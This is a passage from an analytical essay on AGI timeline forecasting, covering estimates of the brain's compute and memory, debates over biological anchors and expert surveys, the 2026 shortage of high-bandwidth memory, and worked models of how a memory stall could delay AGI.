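Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels are those that participants at their workshop considered most plausible. Emulating a particular brain may well take more computation than matching its abilities. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He warns that the science is far from settled and that finding the software may be very hard.

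Carlsmith's estimates also assume that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. He acknowledges that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck, and gives an example from brain simulation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths that his simulation needed, so the program used extra computation to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

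### Estimates of what the brain stores

Most estimates of the brain's memory, like Moravec's, multiply the number of synapses by the information each one holds. Moravec and Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* both put the number of synapses at about 100 trillion. Neuroscientists long thought that each synapse in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, stored one or two bits. Researchers then measured synapses there closely enough to distinguish 26 sizes, as Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* reports, which is equivalent to about 4.7 bits per synapse. A newer method described by the Salk Institute (2024) gives 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

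Human memory can also be estimated from how much information a person takes in, rather than from synapses. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) puts conversing, solving a Rubik's cube and playing video games at about ten bits a second. Someone who took in ten bits a second for 16 hours a day over 70 years, and remembered all of it, would store less than two gigabytes. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain only about a billion bits.

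| Basis | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, information retained | about 10^9 bits | 0.125 gigabytes |
| Ten bits a second for 70 years | 1.5 × 10^10 bits | 1.8 gigabytes |
| Older view of the synapse | 10^14 × 1 to 2 bits | 12.5 to 25 terabytes |
| Salk Institute | 10^14 × 4.1 to 4.6 bits | 51 to 58 terabytes |
| Moravec | 10^14 × 8 bits | 100 terabytes |
| Izhikevich's simulation | all synaptic strengths | 10,000 terabytes |

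The largest figure is 80 million times the smallest, but the figures measure different things. Landauer counted what people can be shown to remember. That leaves out most of what a brain needs to see, walk or understand a sentence, including any structure it inherits. A machine with Landauer's 125 megabytes could store the memories but would have no room for the mind that uses them. The synapse estimates are the better guide to a whole system, and AI Impacts (2015) settled on 10 to 100 terabytes. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, the top of Carlsmith's range, the estimates in the synapse rows are ten times larger.

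AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) put the price of storing 10 to 100 terabytes at $300 to $3,000, or $30 a terabyte. Disks that cheap are far too slow for running a language model, so the relevant price is that of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### What an error in the requirement costs

The date formula implies that an error in the requirement shifts the date by fewer years when hardware grows faster. The last column below uses effective compute, which doubles about every three and a half months at the rates in *From AGI to ASI*, with hardware doubling every two years.

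| Error in the requirement | Doublings | At two years each | At nine months each | At 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Factor of 10^4 (10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s) | 13.3 | 27 years | 10 years | 4 years |
| Factor of 10^8 (10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s) | 26.6 | 53 years | 20 years | 8 years |

In 2015, Grace calculated when the computing power in each estimate of the brain's capacity would cost $100 an hour, assuming that computing became ten times cheaper every four years. At that slow pace, the dates ranged from 2009 to 2055, which she called a "half-century long haze".

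The best reply to the complaint that nobody knows how much compute AGI requires is that fast growth removes much of the resulting uncertainty about the date. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, even Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 moves the date by only four years. This reply has two weaknesses.

An error in the estimate of the brain's size becomes a larger error in training compute. A model ten times as large needs about ten times as many training tokens, so it takes about 100 times the training compute. If model size is uncertain by a factor of 10^4, training compute is uncertain by a factor of 10^8, and the third row applies instead of the second.

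Fast growth also has to last until the requirement is met, and the rise in spending behind much of it cannot go on for long. If growth fell back to doubling every two years while developers were still short by a factor of 1,000, they would wait 20 years instead of less than three. The size of the requirement therefore matters much more if it lies just beyond the reach of the current boom than if it lies within it.

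Errors in the memory requirement shift the date more. Epoch AI found that memory capacity per chip doubles every four years, so a tenfold error moves the date by 13 years. AI Impacts' range of 10 to 100 terabytes would therefore leave the date uncertain by that much, although a developer can shorten the wait by linking more chips.

### Whether scale is enough

Some skeptics think no amount of compute would be enough for current methods to reach AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, says language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. He argues that they lack an internal model of how the physical world behaves, which a mind needs to predict the results of its actions and plan. If he is right, the date of AGI depends on when somebody finds the missing idea.

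LeCun has argued that because a language model builds its answer one token at a time, small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. If the model has a fixed chance of a fatal error in each hour of work, its chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. METR roughly measures this with its time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. On April 20, 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey of AI forecasters, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate. Assuming each model's rate of fatal errors is constant during a task, that rate had fallen from about 15% an hour to 7%.

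This result counts against the claim that language models cannot sustain long tasks, because errors that keep halving can be overcome. It does not test LeCun's claim about the physical world, since METR's tasks are mostly software. He could be right about household robots even if language models take over most office work. For a forecaster who defines AGI by intellectual work, LeCun's objection matters only if that work also depends on the kind of understanding he means.

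New ideas have also arrived without stopping the trend. In his review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten identifies a jump in time horizons around 2024, when developers began letting models use more computation while answering. Cotra's model had no input for this. Alexander thinks the jump was too small to be the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky expected, and that AI has otherwise improved in step with compute. A skeptic can fairly respond that nobody had predicted when that advance would come, and that steady improvement does not show how much more is needed to reach AGI.

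### Bounds instead of dates

Defenders of the method say that skeptics misstate its claim, since Cotra's report gave a spread of dates rather than a single one. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes the spread as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also published results for other assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists a median of 2090 for her conservative settings and 2040 for her aggressive ones, with the chance of transformative AI by 2036 ranging from 2% to 45%.

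Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found Cotra's forecast useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that its value lies in limiting the plausible dates. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objected that Yudkowsky had given the impression that Cotra assumed AGI would come from modern machine learning. A bound does not require that assumption, because if training a brain-sized model by brute force would work and companies could afford it by 2050, a cheaper method could only bring the date forward.

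Yudkowsky's own argument partly supports this reading. He says that knowledge almost always increases, so an estimate that assumes today's methods will tend to be too late. That makes it a poor central guess but a reasonable outer limit. However, he rejects the wide spread of dates as a defense, because averaging unsound estimates does not produce a sound one. The limit also fails if LeCun is right that brute-force training would not work at all.

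It is also hard to find a method with a better record. John McCarthy, who put theory ahead of hardware, founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, according to Moravec, whom Muehlhauser quotes. Yudkowsky concedes that in 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human control. He cites the writer Charles Platt's rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away, and Cotra's 2020 report fit it. But in 2022 she revised her median to only 18 years away, and many forecasters have since given much shorter estimates.

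### What the expert panel expects

Forecasters who do not rely on a hardware formula give later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the survey of April and May 2026, which defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. This price limit makes hardware part of the definition, because a capable system that needed too many racks of memory-heavy hardware would be too expensive to qualify.

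The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

Press reports and forecasters often drop the condition, but it changes the forecast. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. The even-odds date is a few years later than Cotra's original median and decades later than the compute-based forecasts of late 2026, though the panel's definition is stricter than most.

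Expert opinion is no firmer a basis for dating AGI than hardware trends. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast in the large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier between surveys a year apart, and that different wordings of the same question shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The panel's shorter-range forecasts also seem to underestimate the pace of progress. Its median forecast for the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which Mythos had nearly reached before the survey closed. Its median forecast for 2030 was eight hours, but at the doubling times of 4 to 5.5 months that the AI Futures Project has used, the horizon would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

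## Whether memory growth is stalling

Whether memory growth is stalling depends on the measure. Manufacturers have almost stopped shrinking memory cells, but the total memory bandwidth of shipped AI chips has grown about fourfold a year. Memory per chip and per scale-up system grew quickly until 2025 and then paused on Nvidia's hardware. The 2026 shortage does not show that growth has stalled, because a product can be scarce while its output is growing fast.

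### DRAM density and price

A DRAM cell stores one bit as charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. Fitting more cells on a given area of silicon gives a factory more memory from each wafer. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that the density of DRAM cells once doubled every 18 months, growing a hundredfold each decade, which was faster than processors improved. In the decade before the paper, it only doubled. Growth in processor density had also slowed, but was still 30 to 40% every two years.

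Prices also fell more slowly than before. During what Patel and colleagues call DRAM's golden age, the price of a bit fell a thousandfold in 20 years, halving every two years. In the decade to 2024 it fell tenfold, halving every three years. Even that rate depends on where in the industry's boom-and-bust cycle the count starts. The 16-gigabit chip, still the most common in 2024, cost about $3 per gigabyte when it reached volume production eight years earlier. The price then rose to nearly $5 and fell back to about $3.

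In 2026 memory prices rose sharply instead of falling. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, gives estimates by the market-research firm TrendForce for contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. These prices rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and will likely rise another 20% in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) puts TrendForce's fourth-quarter forecast lower, at 10 to 15%. Over the three quarters, prices would rise by a factor of 2.8 to 3. If prices otherwise halve every three years, that increase would reverse more than four years of price declines.

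These rates undermine one of the older forecasts, the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, which assumed that memory per dollar would double every 1.4 years. Memory per dollar has grown more slowly than that.

### On-chip memory

SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor itself, has come closest to a complete stop. *HBM*, a talk by the memory consultant Greenberg (2025), notes that SRAM gains little when chipmakers move to a finer manufacturing process. Published cell sizes from TSMC, which makes most AI processors, show the same thing. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell shrank from 0.074 square micrometers in the 16-nanometer process of 2015 to 0.021 in the 5-nanometer process of 2020, so density doubled about every 2.7 years. The cell was still 0.021 square micrometers in the main version of the 3-nanometer process in 2023, and the 2-nanometer process that followed improved density by roughly a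 tenth. At the rate since 2020, a doubling would take more than 30 years.

Designers have still added on-chip memory, partly by giving it more of the chip's area. Nvidia's P100 had 4 megabytes of shared cache in 2016, and the H100 had 50 in 2022. But SRAM costs about 100 times as much per byte as DRAM, according to Patel and colleagues, so it cannot cheaply replace DRAM for holding a large model.

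### High-bandwidth memory per chip

The amount of memory attached to each AI chip has grown much faster than the density of the memory cells. Nvidia's leading chip had 16 gigabytes of HBM in 2016 and 288 in 2025, doubling every 2.2 years. Bandwidth rose from 732 gigabytes a second in 2016 to 19,200 on Rubin, the 2026 chip, doubling every 2.1 years. In Epoch AI's broader data for 2010 to 2023, capacity doubled only every four years, but that period ends before the H200 and its successors raised capacity from 80 gigabytes to 288.

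Most of the extra capacity came from using more silicon. The P100 had four stacks of memory, each with four layers, and each layer was a die (a single piece of silicon) that held 8 gigabits. Rubin has eight stacks of twelve layers, at 24 gigabits per die. The increase in capacity is therefore:

**2 (stacks) × 3 (layers per stack) × 3 (bits per die) = 18**

Only the last factor reflects progress in the dies. A threefold gain in ten years is a doubling every 6.3 years, and larger dies probably account for part of it.

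Bandwidth depends even less on the cell. Patel and colleagues calculate that the cells in an HBM die could supply about 16 times as much data as its connections can carry. Engineers can therefore raise bandwidth without improving the cell, by adding connections or sending signals through them faster. HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as the previous one. The standard runs each connection at 8 billion bits a second, so one stack delivers about 2 terabytes a second and eight stacks deliver about 16.

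Nvidia sought more memory bandwidth for Rubin than the standard offers, but has had to lower its announced target. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports that the target rose from 13 terabytes a second in early 2025 to 22 in January 2026. In September 2026 Nvidia lowered the published figure for its main rack to 19.2 without explanation. That gives Rubin 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB300, down from 2.75 times under the January target. Nvidia made a larger cut to its eight-chip server, reducing bandwidth by 26% and memory from 2.3 terabytes to 2. Even with these cuts, the increase in bandwidth is well above the long-run trend for a single year.

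### Memory per linked system

A scale-up system can gain memory through more memory on each chip or more chips in the group. The HBM in Nvidia's eight-chip server grew from 128 gigabytes with P100s in 2016 to 640 gigabytes with H100s in 2022, doubling every 2.6 years. Nvidia then moved to 72-chip racks, and the GB300 rack of 2025 had 20.7 terabytes, 32 times as much as the H100 server.

From 2016 to 2026, memory per Nvidia system rose about 160-fold, doubling every 1.4 years. Memory per chip grew 18-fold and the number of chips per system grew ninefold. But the latest system, the Rubin rack, has the same 20.7 terabytes as its predecessor, the GB300 rack.

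Not every company has paused memory growth along with Nvidia. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists AMD's Helios rack at 31 terabytes, 50% more than Nvidia's, with 432 gigabytes on each chip. Google's systems already had more memory than either.

### Total bandwidth shipped

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, doubling about every six months. Epoch AI treats the total as a rough measure of the world's capacity to run AI models.

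Epoch AI made the estimate by multiplying the number of chips of each type shipped each quarter by that type's bandwidth. The data cover Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia reported sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the two have different memory, so Epoch AI had to estimate the H200's share. It assumed that this share followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. It generated many curves and gave more weight to those that matched six pieces of public evidence, including signs that the H200 made up about 5% of the combined sales in the second quarter of 2024 and 85% by early 2025.

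This part of the method is complex but has little effect on the result. The evidence points to about 2 million H200s, each with 1.45 terabytes a second more memory bandwidth than an H100. Counting them all as H100s would lower the total by about 4%. Epoch AI also varied its assumptions about which variants of each chip companies bought, and found a total of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

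The starting date has more effect on the growth rate. A running total that begins at zero grows faster at first than the yearly shipments added to it. If shipments tripled every year, the total would go from 1 to 4 to 13 to 40, growing fourfold at first and then about threefold. Starting the count in 2022 therefore accounts for some of the 4.1. The total also includes chips still in warehouses or no longer in use.

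Total memory bandwidth can grow fast even when memory cells improve slowly, because buyers are getting many more cells. Bandwidth per chip has grown about 1.4 times a year on Nvidia's leading chips. If that held for all AI chips, the number of chips must have grown about 2.9 times a year to account for the growth in total bandwidth. The extra bandwidth per chip came from more memory stacks and more connections. Adding chips, stacks and connections requires more wafers, factory space and money, but not a smaller capacitor.

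Total bandwidth has also kept pace with computing power. It equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s, and Epoch AI put the computing power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100s. The two counts may not end in the same quarter, but they show no sign of bandwidth falling behind since 2022. Because they mostly cover the period before prices jumped in 2026, they cannot show whether the shortage has since slowed growth.

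### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins processors to their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and HBM became the bottleneck during 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon bought nearly all the HBM available in the second half of that year. AI chips used more than 90% of the HBM produced in 2025 as a whole.

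HBM also makes up a growing share of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Allowing for uncertainty in HBM's own cost, the ranges are 48 to 56% and 60 to 67%, so the increase is probably real, though the ranges would overlap if the cost estimates for all components were wrong in the least favorable way. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

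Epoch AI attributes HBM's rising share to chips that carry more of it, so the increase is not a sign of stagnation. The B300, the processor in the GB300 rack, has 288 gigabytes, for example, while the H200 has 141. The sharp price rises came later, in 2026.

Those price rises have since become large enough to affect what else companies can buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that the big cloud companies would spend 47% of their capital budgets on DRAM and flash storage in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rose by half. Of every $100 spent in 2026, $53 would go on everything except memory. In 2027 that $100 would become $150, but only $48 of it would go on everything else, so combined spending on processors, buildings and power would fall by about 9%.

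The forecast price of HBM is higher than these averages suggest. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) puts HBM4 at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes on one Rubin chip would cost $6,900 to $12,700. In 2024 HBM cost at least three times as much as ordinary DRAM, which suggests a price of roughly $10 per gigabyte. The price may therefore rise two- to fourfold between 2024 and 2027.

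### Thinner stacks to make more chips

The shortage may also reduce the amount of memory on future chips. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) listed Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra chip with 1,024 gigabytes in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. Li (2026) reported in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that the company was testing versions with much less. One had only 192 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. By September 2026, Wang (2026) reported a move from twelve-layer to eight-layer memory stacks in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*.

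A manufacturer can make 50% more eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones from the same number of dies. By switching to eight-layer stacks, Nvidia would get enough for 50% more chips, each with a third less memory. The memory would cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte, because every stack needs its own base die however many layers it has. *일단 물량부터 달라"…HBM 품귀에 엔비디아도 눈높이 낮췄다*, a Korean report by 이, describes Samsung and SK Hynix as preparing to mass-produce eight-layer HBM4 for Nvidia from the second quarter of 2027.

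SK Hynix argued that stacks with fewer layers need not hold much less memory, because dies in the next version, HBM4E, hold more. If each die holds 32 gigabits instead of 24, an eight-layer stack would hold 32 gigabytes, slightly less than the 36 in Rubin's current stacks. But the twelve-layer stacks Nvidia planned would have held 48 gigabytes, so eight layers would still provide a third less memory than planned. A similar cut would reduce the planned Kyber rack from 110 terabytes to about 73, which is still more than three times as much as a Rubin rack has.

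Rubin Ultra's specifications are not final. *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить?* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication DigiTimes, says that most Rubin products will keep twelve layers, which does not rule out an eight-layer Rubin Ultra.

### New factories and disputed forecasts

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said in August that the shortage could last through the end of 2030 (The Korea Times, *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029*, 2026). In October the company said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that it had sold essentially all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. Its earnings presentation gave a more modest figure, with long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The sold-out claim may also include looser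 commitments.

A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to begin operating, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. SK Hynix's new sites in Yongin and Cheongju will start volume production in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年*, a Hong Kong news report. The company's plant in Indiana, which will package HBM, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2029. In June SK Hynix brought its schedule for the Yongin complex forward by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

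SK Hynix could afford to expand faster. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and its operating profit was 83 trillion won in the third quarter alone. But new capacity takes time to build, and memory companies have reason to be cautious because past booms ended in collapsing prices. More than 20 companies made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but Patel and colleagues report that three had over 95% of the market by 2024.

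Until the factories open, manufacturers can convert existing DRAM lines to HBM by adding the tools that drill and fill vertical connections through each die. But HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit, so each bit of HBM displaces about three bits of ordinary memory. The amount AI can take from other buyers is also limited. CSIS expects data centers to consume about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. If they took all the rest, their supply would rise by 43%, and could then grow only as fast as total output.

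TrendForce expects the memory shortage to ease much sooner than SK Hynix does. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that in the firm's main scenario, DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. In a weaker scenario, they start falling in late 2027. The firm cites customers who can't absorb higher prices, possible limits on data-center construction, and the factories due to open by 2028. Its supply forecast is the most relevant to a memory stall, and 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*, a Taiwanese news report, says the firm expects the number of DRAM bits produced to keep growing noticeably from 2026 to 2028.

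The two sides are partly talking about different things. Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that TrendForce is forecasting the price of conventional DRAM, while the manufacturers mean the whole memory market, including HBM. Prices can also stop rising while supply remains tight. But the chief executive of Micron, the third large manufacturer, expects 2027 and 2028 to be significantly tighter than 2026, which is hard to reconcile with prices falling from the start of 2028. Talk of scarcity helps manufacturers when they negotiate prices, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. TrendForce is relying on signs of weaker demand that appeared only in the last few months of 2026. A shortage of HBM into 2028 seems likely, since little new capacity can open before then. The outlook for 2030 is much less certain.

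### Why the cell stopped shrinking

For most of DRAM's history, manufacturers could increase supply by shrinking cells, so the same factory produced more bits. Density now doubles only once a decade, so they have to build new factories instead, and a jump in demand therefore raises prices sharply.

The main obstacle is the capacitor. It must hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so engineers made it taller as it became narrower. Patel and colleagues describe capacitors about 1,000 nanometers tall and a few tens of nanometers wide. To make one, a manufacturer must etch a deep, straight hole and coat its walls with several flawless layers, each a few nanometers thick.

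The capacitor in a freshly written memory cell holds about 40,000 electrons, which leak away so quickly that the chip must restore the charge about every 32 milliseconds. To read the cell, the chip releases the charge onto a shared wire, which dilutes the signal about fivefold, and an amplifier at the end of the wire detects what is left. Shrinking the cell weakens the signal, and the amplifier has to shrink too, which makes it less sensitive.

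Stacking gets around the limit on area but adds losses of its own. If each bonding step succeeds with probability p, a stack of n memory dies on a base die survives with probability p^n:

| Success rate per step | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% | 61% |

Real losses grow faster than this, because small misalignments that do no harm in a short stack can add up to a failure in a tall one. The industry standard also limits a stack's height to 775 micrometers, up from 720, which is the thickness of an ordinary silicon wafer. To fit more layers within that limit, manufacturers must make each die thinner, and thin dies warp and break more easily. Designers can't freely add more stacks either, because HBM has to sit right beside the processor, and usually only two of the processor's four edges are available.

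The vertical connections also take up room. SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM fits 85% more bits into each square millimeter than its HBM3, according to *Scaling the Memory Wall*. This difference in density accounts for somewhat more than half of HBM's threefold use of wafer area, and manufacturing losses presumably account for much of the rest.

### Planned ways around the limits

Of the technologies that could restore faster growth, only HBM4 is shipping in volume. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports large shipments from Samsung in the third quarter of 2026. HBM4 mainly improves bandwidth. HBM4E should add capacity with denser dies, and HBM5 is planned for around the end of the decade. All three use essentially the same memory cell.

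Hybrid bonding would join dies directly, without the solder bumps that now separate them, which would make room for 20 layers or more. Manufacturers have repeatedly postponed using it for HBM, and the relaxed height limit lets them reach 16 layers without it.

A more compact cell layout would help all DRAM. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature on the chip. Manufacturers have used a 6F² layout since 2007. A 4F² layout, in which the transistor stands upright beneath the capacitor, would fit up to 50% more cells into the same area, or about six years of progress at the recent rate. Manufacturers disagree about whether it is worth pursuing. CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, demonstrated the layout in 2023 and is trying to bring it to market. According to headlines in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), a senior Micron executive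 said the company had studied 4F² for 20 years and saw no practical way to keep shrinking it.

3D DRAM, which is still in development, would change the trend more fundamentally. Manufacturers would build many layers of cells within a single die, as they already do for flash storage, and could then add capacity without shrinking the cell. If it works, density could go back to doubling every few years, but no one can yet reliably predict when.

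Flash itself is another candidate. In 2025 the storage company Sandisk announced high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks memory dies and provides many times HBM's capacity. Sandisk planned to deliver samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first systems in 2027. Flash is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing, so it is better suited to storing a model's parameters, which don't change while the model runs, than the KV cache, which grows with every token.

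### Which series have stalled

| Series | Period | Change | Doubling time | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM density | 2020 to 2025 | about 1.1 times | over 30 years | stalled |
| DRAM density | decade to 2024 | 2 times | 10 years (once 1.5) | slowed almost to a stall |
| DRAM per dollar | decade to 2024 | 10 times | 3 years (once 2) | slowed |
| DRAM per dollar | last three quarters of 2026 | down by about two thirds | none | reversed |
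| HBM capacity per Nvidia chip | 2016 to 2025 | 18 times | 2.2 years | flat since 2025 |
| HBM bandwidth per Nvidia chip | 2016 to 2026 | 26 times | 2.1 years | still growing |
| Memory per Nvidia scale-up system | 2016 to 2026 | 160 times | 1.4 years | flat since 2025 |
| Total bandwidth shipped | since 2022 | 4.1 times a year | 6 months | growing fast, at least until the shortage |

One flat year in capacity per chip is weak evidence of a stall, because capacity has always risen in steps. Nvidia sold an 80-gigabyte version of the A100 in 2020, and its leading chip still had 80 gigabytes in 2023. Capacity then more than tripled in about two years. If Rubin Ultra arrives in 2027 with no more memory than Rubin, the present pause will still be shorter than the one from 2020 to 2023. A longer pause would be stronger evidence of a stall, particularly if HBM remained scarce after the new factories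 opened in 2028.

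## How many years a memory stall would add

A five-year stall in memory growth might delay AGI by five years, or not at all. The delay depends on whether memory is the binding constraint (the input whose shortage currently limits the result) and on how far developers can make up for a memory shortage with extra compute.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs 32 times the compute and 32 times the memory of today's best machine, and that both double every two years. A 32-fold increase takes five doublings, so the best machine would have enough of both in ten years.

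Suppose AGI strictly needs both compute and memory. If memory stops growing for five years and then resumes its old pace, compute reaches the required level after 10 years and memory after 15, so the stall adds five years. If memory keeps growing but doubles only every four years, it reaches the required level after 20 years, which adds ten, and if it never grows again, AGI never arrives.

Strict need is an extreme assumption, because engineers can often spend computation to save memory. A simple way to allow for this is to give the two resources equal weight:

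**hardware level = √(compute × memory)**

Compute and memory are measured as multiples of today's amounts. AGI still requires a level of 32, so their product must reach 1,024. If memory never grows again, compute must grow 1,024-fold, which takes ten doublings, or 20 years.

| What memory does | Wait if AGI strictly needs both | Wait if compute partly replaces memory | Wait under strict need if memory is only 4 times short |
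|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Freezes for five years, then grows as before | 15 years | 12.5 years | 10 years |
| Doubles every four years | 20 years | 13.3 years | 10 years |
| Freezes for good | never | 20 years | never |

In the last column, memory was not the binding constraint. It would have been ready after four years, six years before compute, so it could stand still for up to six years without changing the date. Under strict need, the rule for a temporary freeze is:

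**delay = length of the freeze − years by which memory was ahead of compute**

A negative result means no delay.

Equal weights are only a guess, and nobody has measured the actual weights for AI. If memory has weight w and compute has 1 − w, a permanent freeze in memory growth lengthens the ten-year wait to 10 ÷ (1 − w) years, which is 12.5 years if w is 0.2 and 50 years if w is 0.8.

Some published models use a similar square root for compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, models the pace of capability research as proportional to the square root of its compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace. If a memory shortage left a developer with a quarter less research compute, progress in that model would slow by about 13%. Research would continue even if hardware stopped growing, because the amount of hardware sets the speed of progress.

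The table also assumes that memory never catches up with its old trend. If memory jumped back to that trend before the tenth year, much as capacity per chip jumped after its pause from 2020 to 2023, the freeze would add no years in any column.

### Taking the slowest input as the growth rate

A teaching calculator on a Stanford course website assumes that usable compute strictly needs four inputs, so it grows only as fast as the slowest-growing one. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, memory bandwidth 28%, energy capacity 15% and network bandwidth 35%, so energy limits growth in usable compute to 15%. If a user raises energy growth to 50%, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck and usable compute grows 28% a year. The page cites Liebig's law of the minimum, the principle that a plant grows only as much as its scarcest nutrient allows.

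Under Liebig's law, the scarcest input limits growth, and the slowest-growing input is not always the scarcest. A developer with plenty of spare memory can let it grow slowly for years before running short, as in the last column of the table above. Finding the bottleneck therefore requires knowing both how large each shortfall is and how fast it is closing.

The calculator also compares rates that measure different things. Its figure for chips is the total computing power that manufacturers produce in a year, while its figure for memory is the improvement in bandwidth from one generation of chip to the next. Buyers can get more total bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, or 310%, the same as the calculator's default for growth in demand. A thousandfold increase takes 28 years at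 28% a year, but less than five at Epoch AI's rate.

Energy has a similar problem. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so computing power can grow faster than the electricity supply.

The page describes the calculator as a "pedagogical toy" and warns that it treats the inputs as independent and does not separate training from running models. Anyone estimating the effect of a stall has to choose between the two memory rates. Memory per chip or per linked system matters when a single model has to fit on the hardware and respond quickly, while total memory matters for how many copies the world can run.

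### Freezing the size of models

The largest model a company can serve at 80 tokens a second on 2026 hardware is projected to have 20 trillion parameters. The 2028 model that would make the best use of its training compute would have 240 trillion. If the limit stayed at 20 trillion, that model would be 12 times too large to serve at that speed.

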